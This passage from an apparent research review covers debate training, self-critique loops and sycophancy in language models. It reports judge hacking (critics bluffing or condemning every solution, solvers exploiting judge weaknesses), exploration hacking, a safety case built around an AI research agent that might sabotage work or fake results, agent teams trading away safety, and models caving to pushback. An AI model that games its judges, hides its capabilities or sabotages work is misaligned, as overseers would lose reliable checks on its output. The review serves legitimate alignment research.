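Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team that trained debaters on easier mathematics at about the same time. That team's solvers also became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse. The critics learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In a longer format, critics first agreed with the solution and attacked it only in their final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

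Solvers were able to improve while the judge got worse because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions but 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. They think this led the team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, both roles still had skills to learn. Their explanation is plausible, because a critic with few real faults left to find can win more often mainly by exaggerating. But the word limits may matter just as much, because the DeepMind critics also came to dominate when there were no limits, and the other team's critics could write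 several hundred words. Varying the difficulty and the word limit separately would help show how much each matters.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. Its models wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side drew several versions at random and used the one that the judge scored most favourably. If there are N versions and a side draws n of them, with replacement, the chance that it uses the version ranked r from the bottom is

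(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

If there are 50 versions, the one the judge likes best has a 2% chance of being selected with a single draw and an 18% chance with ten. Increasing n, the number of draws, therefore simulates harder training, and the researchers can do this for one side at a time.

The experiment used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding a critique prevented that drop. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

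In this small experiment, choosing the most effective critiques had no detectable advantage over using ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues inferred the opposite, that the critic must train alongside the solver, because debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one in their preliminary runs.

Both results could be right. Training can teach a model a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic may not learn to counter it. Picking the best of 50 solutions to one question can't teach the model such a trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and plans to compare its method with real training.

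### Why some judges give way sooner

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it oversees. If the gap between them matters more, each new generation of models will be harder to train safely with judges from the previous one. If the judge's own skill matters more, developers can make progress by improving judges, even if the models remain more capable. Weakening the judge in the DeepMind experiment both lowered its skill and widened the gap, so the results don't show which matters more.

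Wang tried to do so by training two sizes of model against judges of different sizes and families, in 12 pairings. The study measured how many of the wrong solutions that the judge would originally have rejected it now accepted. If FPR is the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is the share it accepted before training, this *fooled fraction* is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

In one planned comparison, a model with 0.5 billion parameters faced a judge with 3 billion, and a model with 1.5 billion faced a judge with 7 billion. The smaller judge had the greater lead over its model in relative size and in measured skill. If this gap determined how quickly h reached one half, h should have taken at least as long with the smaller judge. Instead, it took about 26 steps with the smaller judge and about 90 with the larger one. It later levelled off at 0.82 and 0.41, respectively.

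Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones before training tended to end up less badly fooled. Size alone predicted this poorly, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families levelled off between 0.37 and 0.85. But with so few pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve about as many problems as that model. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the system they oversee.

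### Training a critic to give probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, where the critic estimates the probability of each subclaim, was designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play it. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages. More capable models decided whether subclaims were true. The estimator's penalty for each subclaim was its *Brier score*,

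(y − p)²

where p is its probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always says 0.5 pays 0.25 every time and gives the judge no information.

In the printed transcript, the trained estimator's probabilities were all close to 0.5. During training with the smallest model, its accuracy hovered around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover often chose subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

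Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models can learn to follow them, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The evidence for this is weak, because they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes, and their largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The prover hardly changed, so it had not learned to exploit the game, and the experiment can't show what skilled players would do. Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments. They do show that this kind of training needs a way to get started.

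### A safety case that depends on debate training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate before they use it and keep doing so during use. The argument has four premises:

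1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During use, the error rate does not rise above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues said the argument was not strong with the techniques available at the time. The later training results support some parts of it and weaken others.

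Kenton and colleagues provide modest support for the premise about equilibrium. They matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Critics stopped clearly improving about a quarter of the way through training and solvers about 40% of the way through, with no sign of the two sides cycling between strategies. But players can settle on strategies that aren't the best ones. A model might even avoid certain arguments on purpose so that training never strengthens them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a major gap, and none of these experiments tested for it. The sketch was also written with prover-estimator debate in mind, and the failure of Guan and Hou's training slightly weakens the premise for that protocol.

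The results most weaken the premise that good play means few mistakes. Buhl and colleagues defend it by imagining a procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each line of argument. Their defence requires debate to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and those answers to be mostly true. The judge's random errors should average out during training, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones, as happened in Wang's experiments and in the DeepMind runs without a critic. Adding a critic reduced the harm, which supports the premise. But even at its best, the debate-trained solver was wrong on about a quarter of the problems, and word limits were needed to stop the critics from taking over.

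Buhl and colleagues also want a game in which both debaters do best by being honest, but the DeepMind critics did well by bluffing. Bluffing by critics may be tolerable if developers keep only the solver's answers, but they then need separate evidence that the solver is honest. The DeepMind debates had at most three turns and never split a claim into smaller ones, so they are only a limited test of the deeper debates in the sketch.

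The best support for the premise about errors during use is that accuracy held up through long training with a critic. Without a critic, more training made the solver worse, so continuing to train an agent during use is a safeguard only if the judge remains reliable. The DeepMind team also measured accuracy on new problems of the same kind as those in training, but an agent doing research would meet unfamiliar tasks, and its error rate might rise before the next round of training could correct it.

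None of the training experiments bears directly on whether a given error rate is safe. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst, that every error is part of a coordinated attempt at sabotage, and ask how many bad actions such an attempt would need. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and ε is 0.001, it will take about ten bad actions on average. That might be acceptable if sabotage takes 100, but not if it takes five. Buhl and colleagues also suggest a limit on the total harm over T decisions, which grows no faster than in proportion to

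ρk√T + ρε′T

ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions between rounds of training. When both terms are divided by T, the first shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps working, but the second stays at ρε′. More frequent training therefore can't make up for a debate game that rewards too many wrong answers.

As an extra safeguard, the developers would hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. But a false result that exploits a systematic weakness in the judge could pass every debate.

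## When the critic is the same model or a copy of it

In many of the debates above, copies of one model argued both sides, but a separate model or person judged them. Many AI systems have no separate judge, so the model that writes a draft also criticises it and decides when it is good enough.

When a model critiques itself, it usually drafts an answer, looks for faults in it, revises it, and then either stops or looks for faults again.

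Systems differ in who criticises, what the critic can use and when the loop ends. The critic may be the same model in the same conversation, a fresh copy that sees only the draft, or a copy with extra training. It may rely only on its own knowledge, which researchers call *intrinsic* self-correction, or it may be able to run programs and search the web. Tools don't remove every difficulty, because a model can receive an accurate error report and still blame the wrong cause, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

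The loop may end after a fixed number of rounds, when the program passes some tests, or when the critic finds no more faults. The last rule is risky because the critic can miss a fault that is still there. Suppose it detects a certain fault 60% of the time, but the revisions never remove it. The loop ends the first time the critic misses the fault, which has a 40% chance of happening in the first round and a 92% chance within five. The manager then gets a faulty program and a truthful report that the latest review found nothing wrong. She would learn more from the number of reviews that did find something.

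### The circularity argument

A more basic worry applies even to a single review:

1. A critic that is a copy of the author shares the author's errors.
2. A critic does not object to an error it shares.
3. So a claim that rests on such an error passes the review as easily as a true claim.
4. Passing a review supports a claim only to the extent that a false claim would have been less likely to pass.

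If this is right, a claim gains almost no support from passing its author's own review. Tayal and colleagues call circularity the main challenge for self-critique.

Copies of a model share some of its errors. If a model has picked up the false belief that clashing bookings always end up side by side after sorting, so has its copy. If nobody has told the model that the hall needs half an hour for cleaning between bookings, neither it nor its copy can discover this by rereading the program. But models choose their words partly at random, so one copy may make a slip that another avoids. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt. Taking the most common of nine answers to each problem raised this to 88.2%, which could not have happened if the model had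 made the same mistakes every time.

The premise that a critic doesn't object to errors it shares is also too strong, because finding a flaw can be easier than avoiding it. A model might write the faulty comparison without thinking about long bookings, then notice the missed clash when it works through three bookings by hand, even though it has learned nothing new. This reply holds when the critic can check the answer without relying on the original mistake, but not when its only check is to reason again from the same false belief or when it lacks a fact it needs to see the problem.

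The argument also applies only to what a *passed* review shows. If a copy objects that the program misses a clash, and the manager confirms this with three bookings, it doesn't matter that the objection came from a copy. Self-critique can therefore be a good way to find faults even when it is a poor way to show that none remain.

### Critics that help people

In early experiments, people decided what to make of a model's criticism. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People found about 50% more faults with the help of such critiques. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though the faults in those summaries were harder to find. They could also use the criticism to improve the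 summaries, which the smallest models could not do. The measurements suggested that even large models could sometimes recognise a flawed summary without being able to say what was wrong with it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs so they could test the critic on known errors. The critic caught many more of these bugs than contractors with a median of five years' experience, who spent around 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints.

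Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. The team controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training. For a user, the best setting depends on how false alarms are handled. A manager who can test a suspected fault in a minute can tolerate many false alarms, but a model that rewrites its program after every complaint may ruin a good program. People who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

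### Critics that nobody checks

Huang and colleagues took the person out. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds, and nobody told it whether it was right. All four models got worse:

| Model | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
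| Llama 2 | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |

The drops for GPT-4 Turbo amount to two or three questions out of 200 and may be due to chance, but the other drops are harder to explain that way. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and that asking them to look for problems could lead them to change a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had reported success. Some had used the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as the model was right, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Under that rule, even random guessing appears to be self-correction. Someone who guesses a different one of five options each time will find the answer within three guesses 60% of the time. Another study had included helpful instructions in the request for criticism but not in the original request.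 When Huang and colleagues gave the model full instructions from the start, its first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

### When revision pays

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and m the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

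which is an improvement only if

a < c / (c + m)

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured these rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. When the model wrote and answered questions to check its draft, it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. At those rates, revision would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 72% but lower an accuracy of 95% to about 90%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 84%. When the model could look things up, it corrected 47.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones, which raises the break-even point to about 91%.

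A strong model might do worse than this suggests, because the few mistakes it still makes are probably hard to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes work by Li, also from 2026, in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

Tie and colleagues' benchmark covered several methods and eleven models. Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition mathematics and from 18.6% to 40.7% on the difficult science questions of GPQA. Reflexion raised accuracy on all six tests when the models had tools, but lowered it by 10 to 19 points on five of the six when they had none. Models built for step-by-step reasoning gained little from most methods, perhaps because they already check their work as they go.

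The large gains on GPQA call for some caution because the models' starting score of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options. This suggests that something other than scientific errors was lowering their scores. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) identifies a likely cause. A model may reach the right answer but write it in a form that the marking software can't read, then write it properly the second time, which raises its score even though the answer hasn't changed. Across several checks, such format repair accounted for most of the apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and provisionally in a much larger one.

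The same thing may explain a result in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), where revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 17.4% to 43.0%. Tie and colleagues had found that a version of that model scored about 82% without revision on problems from the same collection.

The accuracy of another model in that 2026 study, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 80.8% to 72.3% on yes-or-no questions when it revised every answer. Revising only the answers selected in advance by a rule raised its accuracy to 86.0%. Revision must therefore have corrected wrong answers to at least 5.2% of the questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on at least 13.7%.

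*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found gains over ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks where answers are easy to verify, as the reply to the circularity argument predicts. For example, a model can check whether a paragraph meets a list of explicit constraints without repeating the reasoning it used to write the paragraph.

### Noticing a mistake and explaining it

The loop has a model stop and review its work, but a model can also catch an error while it is still writing. Silver, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) by introducing an error at the start of a model's solution and letting the model continue as if the error were its own. In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times her normal pay, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued for a sentence,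 noted that the problem gave the rate as 1.2, and recalculated.

It was less reliable than this example suggests. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 96.4% to 43.1% when its reasoning contained a planted error. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 12.1%, but that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%, so models can notice such errors. However, many of the planted errors contradicted the problem as stated, so a model could find them by rereading the problem. There is no such contradiction to find when the error comes from the model's own mistaken belief.

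In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer beside its own reasoning and asked it to write a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with its hint. Overall accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them repeated themselves or strayed from the problem.

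Even 4.4 points may overstate how much the hints helped. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and some second attempts would have succeeded without a hint. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't diagnose its error when it knows the answer is unlikely to diagnose it without knowing the answer. That seems reasonable for models of this size, although a model might also understand its mistake but be bad at writing hints or following them.

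### Training a critic

If untrained models judge their own work poorly, training might help. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started an author and a critic from the same small model. The author answered a question, the critic commented, and the author revised its answer. Further training updated only the critic.

The obvious way to train the critic is to reward it when the revised answer is right. A critic trained this way mostly encouraged the answering model to leave its answer alone, so fewer right answers were spoiled, but few wrong ones were corrected. The team then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic recommended changes more often, which corrected more mistakes but also spoiled more good answers. Under both rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and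 worse at judging the other kind.

Xi and colleagues therefore first rewarded the critic only for telling right answers from wrong ones. They then added a reward based on the author's revised answer, while keeping some reward for correct verdicts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this critic raised the author's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4% on competition mathematics and from 75.7% to 87.7% on school mathematics. On a set of algebra questions, it raised accuracy by only about two points, but a critic trained only on example critiques lowered it by about four.

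Answering, criticising and revising takes about three times as many responses as answering once. The team compared their method with majority votes among three times as many plain answers, and their method still performed better.

The critic began as a copy of the author, but it was trained with information the author lacked about which of the author's answers were wrong. Its criticism therefore does more than repeat the author's own judgment, at least for the kinds of mistake that appear in training. Some of the benefit carried over to two sets of problems outside its training, where accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% and from 19.4% to 21.4%. All of this depends on having an answer key. Small specialised critics can also outperform much larger general models. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters that were better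 than Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 at choosing between two attempts to use a software tool.

### Critics of critics

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem when they trained a model to mark mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The critic listed a proof's flaws and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its mark, s′, was to an expert's mark, s:

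1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero. A critic that correctly gave the proof a mark of 0, but objected to a valid step, would earn the full reward.

To discourage invented flaws, the team added a second critic, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts rated a collection of critiques, and the second critic learned from those ratings to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the mark. The team then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's rating, so a critique rated zero received no reward. The average rating of the first critic's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate. However, those ratings came from the second critic, and the first critic had been trained to increase them. An independent check by experts would be better evidence that the invented flaws had gone.

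If the second critic also needs a critic, the checking could go on forever, like Govier's regress of arguments. Shao and colleagues can stop after one step because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and because the second critic learned from experts' ratings.

They also found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare it correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. So they rewarded honest self-assessment. For a response in the required format, the reward was

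0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

A model can get a reward of 0.24 for writing a worthless proof and admitting that it is worthless. If it claims the proof is perfect, it gets 0. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the best policy is to find and repair flaws before answering.

In the hardest tests, one model wrote the proofs and also checked them. It revised each proof until the proof passed 64 separate checks or the rounds ran out. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs that the experts accepted in full had passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model had usually found the real flaws in its own proofs.

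This is strong evidence that a model's review of its own work can sometimes be a substantial check. Repetition is part of the reason, because 64 checks can expose a flaw that any one of them would probably miss. But no number of checks will expose a flaw that the model cannot detect. The critic's training carried a related risk. In the last two rounds no person marked the proofs, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no valid flaw in it. An undetectable flaw would then teach the next critic to approve others like it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements, but they could make that comparison because the proofs were of a kind that experts can mark.

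### Copies that discuss without a judge

Developers can let several copies of a model criticise each other instead of appointing one as critic. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, with no judge choosing between them. They did better than a single copy on six tests of reasoning and factual accuracy.

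Several copies produce more answers than one, though, and more answers help even if nobody discusses them. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full set of school mathematics problems, with three copies of GPT-3.5, and compared it with a plain majority vote:

| Answers generated | After discussion | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

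The model scored 76.7% alone. Discussion improved on that, but voting did better with the same number of answers. A second round of discussion added nothing, while three more votes added about three points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the discussion was mostly a way of reaching a consensus. In a vote, each copy answers before seeing the others' answers, so a confident mistake can't spread.

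Later comparisons had similar results. Tayal and colleagues report that current debate methods don't consistently outperform simpler ways of using a single model, and that dividing the criticism among participants helps only when they are really different. Voting is also limited, because it needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to nine different booking programs. It will also confirm a mistake that most copies share.

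Copies can fail as reviewers even when they share no blind spot. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a single AI agent and a team of nine each write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team consisted of a manager and eight programmers, all running on one model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

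Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. With Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, it was about 35 points lower. The researchers then required every piece of work to pass review by dedicated reviewers, the other programmers or the manager. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 for the other models, but mutual review was no more dependable.

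These scores measure which compromise the agents chose, not whether their claims were true, so they don't show that review by copies fails to catch factual errors. But they reveal a problem that the circularity argument leaves out. A single agent running on the same model made the safer choice, so the team's members were capable of it. The transcripts suggest that they mostly kept to their own parts of the job. Teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they saw it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task.

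The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with freedom to change any file. The village hall's program could need something similar if one copy of the model wrote the code that reads the calendar and another wrote the code that compares bookings. Each part might pass its review even if nobody had run the whole program on a party that ends after midnight.

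## Measuring whether a system's answers respond to the merits of an objection

Objections make a system's claims more reliable only if the system accepts good objections and rejects bad ones. A model that accepts every objection will fix the village hall's program when it is faulty but break it when it works. A model that rejects every objection will leave the program unchanged in both cases. A test that includes only faulty programs, or only working ones, will therefore make one of these models look excellent.

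### Holding and giving way

A test of both cases has four possible results:

| | The system holds its claim | The system gives way |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is right | Success | Failure |
| The claim is wrong | Failure | Success |

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) defines a model's *cave rate*, k, as the share of its right answers that it gives up when challenged, and its *correction rate*, c, as the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. On yes-or-no questions, the model therefore keeps 1 − k of its right answers and 1 − c of its wrong ones. The break-even rule for self-revision also applies to challenges, with the cave rate as the share of right answers that the model spoils.

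Suppose two systems each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. A critic then objects to every answer, giving a good reason if the answer is wrong and a bad one if it is right.

| | Right answers held | Right answers given up | Wrong answers held | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn system | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Responsive system | 49 | 21 | 9 | 21 | 70 |

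Both finish with an accuracy of 70%, although the stubborn system ignores the objections completely. The difference matters to someone who has to decide which answers to use. When the stubborn system holds an answer, the answer is still only 70% likely to be right. The responsive system holds 58 answers, of which 49 are right, or about 84%. The likelihood ratio of holding is

(1 − k) / (1 − c)

which is 1 for the stubborn system and about 2.3 for the responsive one. A manager with a threshold of 0.8 could rely on 58 of the responsive system's answers and none of the stubborn system's. She would need other evidence for the 42 answers that the responsive system changed, since only half of them are right after the change.

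The four cells leave out the quality of the objection. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests models with rebuttals that use invented evidence to argue for either a wrong answer or the right one. A model that moves to the right answer because of an invented citation is counted as a success, although it was right by luck. To find out whether merits make the difference, a tester can keep the claim fixed and vary the quality of the objection, or keep the objection's content fixed and vary something that shouldn't matter, such as its tone.

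### Giving way without a good reason

Researchers call a model's tendency to side with its user *sycophancy*. In a 2023 experiment called FlipFlop, just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Later experiments have tried to find out which features of a challenge make models change their answers.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, used multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed. If the model under test was right, they challenged it with a wrong answer from another model, and if it was wrong, they challenged it with a right one. These are the averages for eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4:

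| Form of the challenge | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The other answer alone, in neutral wording | 16% | 32% |
| The other model's full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% |
| Both answers side by side, with no user | 31% | 56% |

The models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones in every row, so the merits had some effect. But they changed their answers most often when the challenge was a flat assertion with no reasons. Seven of the eight models also adopted the other model's argument more often when a user presented it than when they compared the two arguments side by side. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its right answers when a user presented the argument and 43% in the comparison. The arguments were the same, so their quality can't explain the gap. Kim and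 Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and ask it to evaluate both answers.

Oddly, when a model kept its answer against a flat assertion, that was better evidence that the answer was right than when it kept its answer against full reasoning. Models kept 24% of their right answers and 7% of their wrong ones against the flat assertion, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, compared with about 1.6 against full reasoning. Keeping an answer against the flat assertion was therefore fairly good evidence that it was right, but models kept few answers, and giving one up was almost no evidence that it was wrong.

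A persuasive mistake can mislead a model more than a bare suggestion does. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), showing models a wrong solution that another model had produced cut their performance by 34% on average, while two weaker kinds of wrong suggestion cut it by 11% and 7%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the models most easily misled by such suggestions, even though they were among the best without them.

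Tests of newer models show that their answers depend heavily on wording. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 short exchanges and compared each exchange with an otherwise identical copy without the user's pushback. This control is important because models sometimes change their answers even without pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on some of the harder arithmetic problems.

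On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the mild dispute. Claude Opus 5 did not move in response to either. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so it makes little sense to ask which model is the most sycophantic without specifying what the user says.

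The moral questions were labeled with the consensus view, but Huang and Zhang did not treat these labels as the truth. Their figures therefore measure how far the models' verdicts moved, not whether the models were right to keep them. On the arithmetic problems, which had definite answers, they found one model that recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, and another that abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting only the changes would have made both models look unstable.

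### When a bare challenge helps

"Are you sure?" can prompt a model to check its work, even though it isn't an objection. Lee told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before they answered again. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and gave up 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and gave up 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Evaluations that cut replies short can therefore make a model look worse at reconsidering than it is.

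*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a much worse outcome. Its two models gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback but corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers the accuracy of any model that starts out right more than about a quarter of the time.

More thought is also unlikely to help a model that lacks the relevant fact. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the answers, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. But models also dropped many right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. They followed the answer the user supplied, and being told they were wrong made little difference.

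Tran also gave models a sentence retrieved from a collection of documents. The models corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer and at most 16% when it did not. For this kind of question, a critic who only says that the model is wrong does very little to help it correct the error.

### Firmness and openness to correction

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced the tendency to drop an answer under objection across 13 versions of open models. The tendency was largely absent before the training that turns a model into an assistant and present in every version after it. When the objection named an alternative, most of the models with this training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. By contrast, the commercial models Huang and Zhang studied changed their answers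 far more often on questions where those answers already varied.

If assistant training causes sycophancy, further training might remove it, but that can also make a model less likely to correct its answers when given evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that had been right adopted a suggested wrong answer, and how often a model that had been wrong accepted a reference note with real evidence. Llama 3.1 8B adopted the wrong answer 71% of the time and accepted the evidence 61% of the time. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 17% and 54%.

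All four models accepted the evidence 7 to 15 points less often when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. This may be reasonable, since a reference work deserves more trust than a stranger's opinion, but the models could not check that the note came from a reference work.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave way to pressure 33 points less often but also accepted reference notes 54 points less often. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training improved both rates, so the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting notes is common but not inevitable. Training on both goals together reduced the conflict without removing it. Lee found a similar link by altering the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. When the model had to answer immediately, the change cut giving way to pressure from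 6.1% to zero and correction from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Published scores do not always measure whether a system responds to the merits of an objection. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic defines sycophancy in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On its scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These figures do not show how often either model accepts a sound correction.

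### Sound corrections that do not get through

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use good criticism. A model attempted a problem, and if its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, when available, the full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The first model then tried again, for up to ten attempts in total. The team tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine sets of problems.

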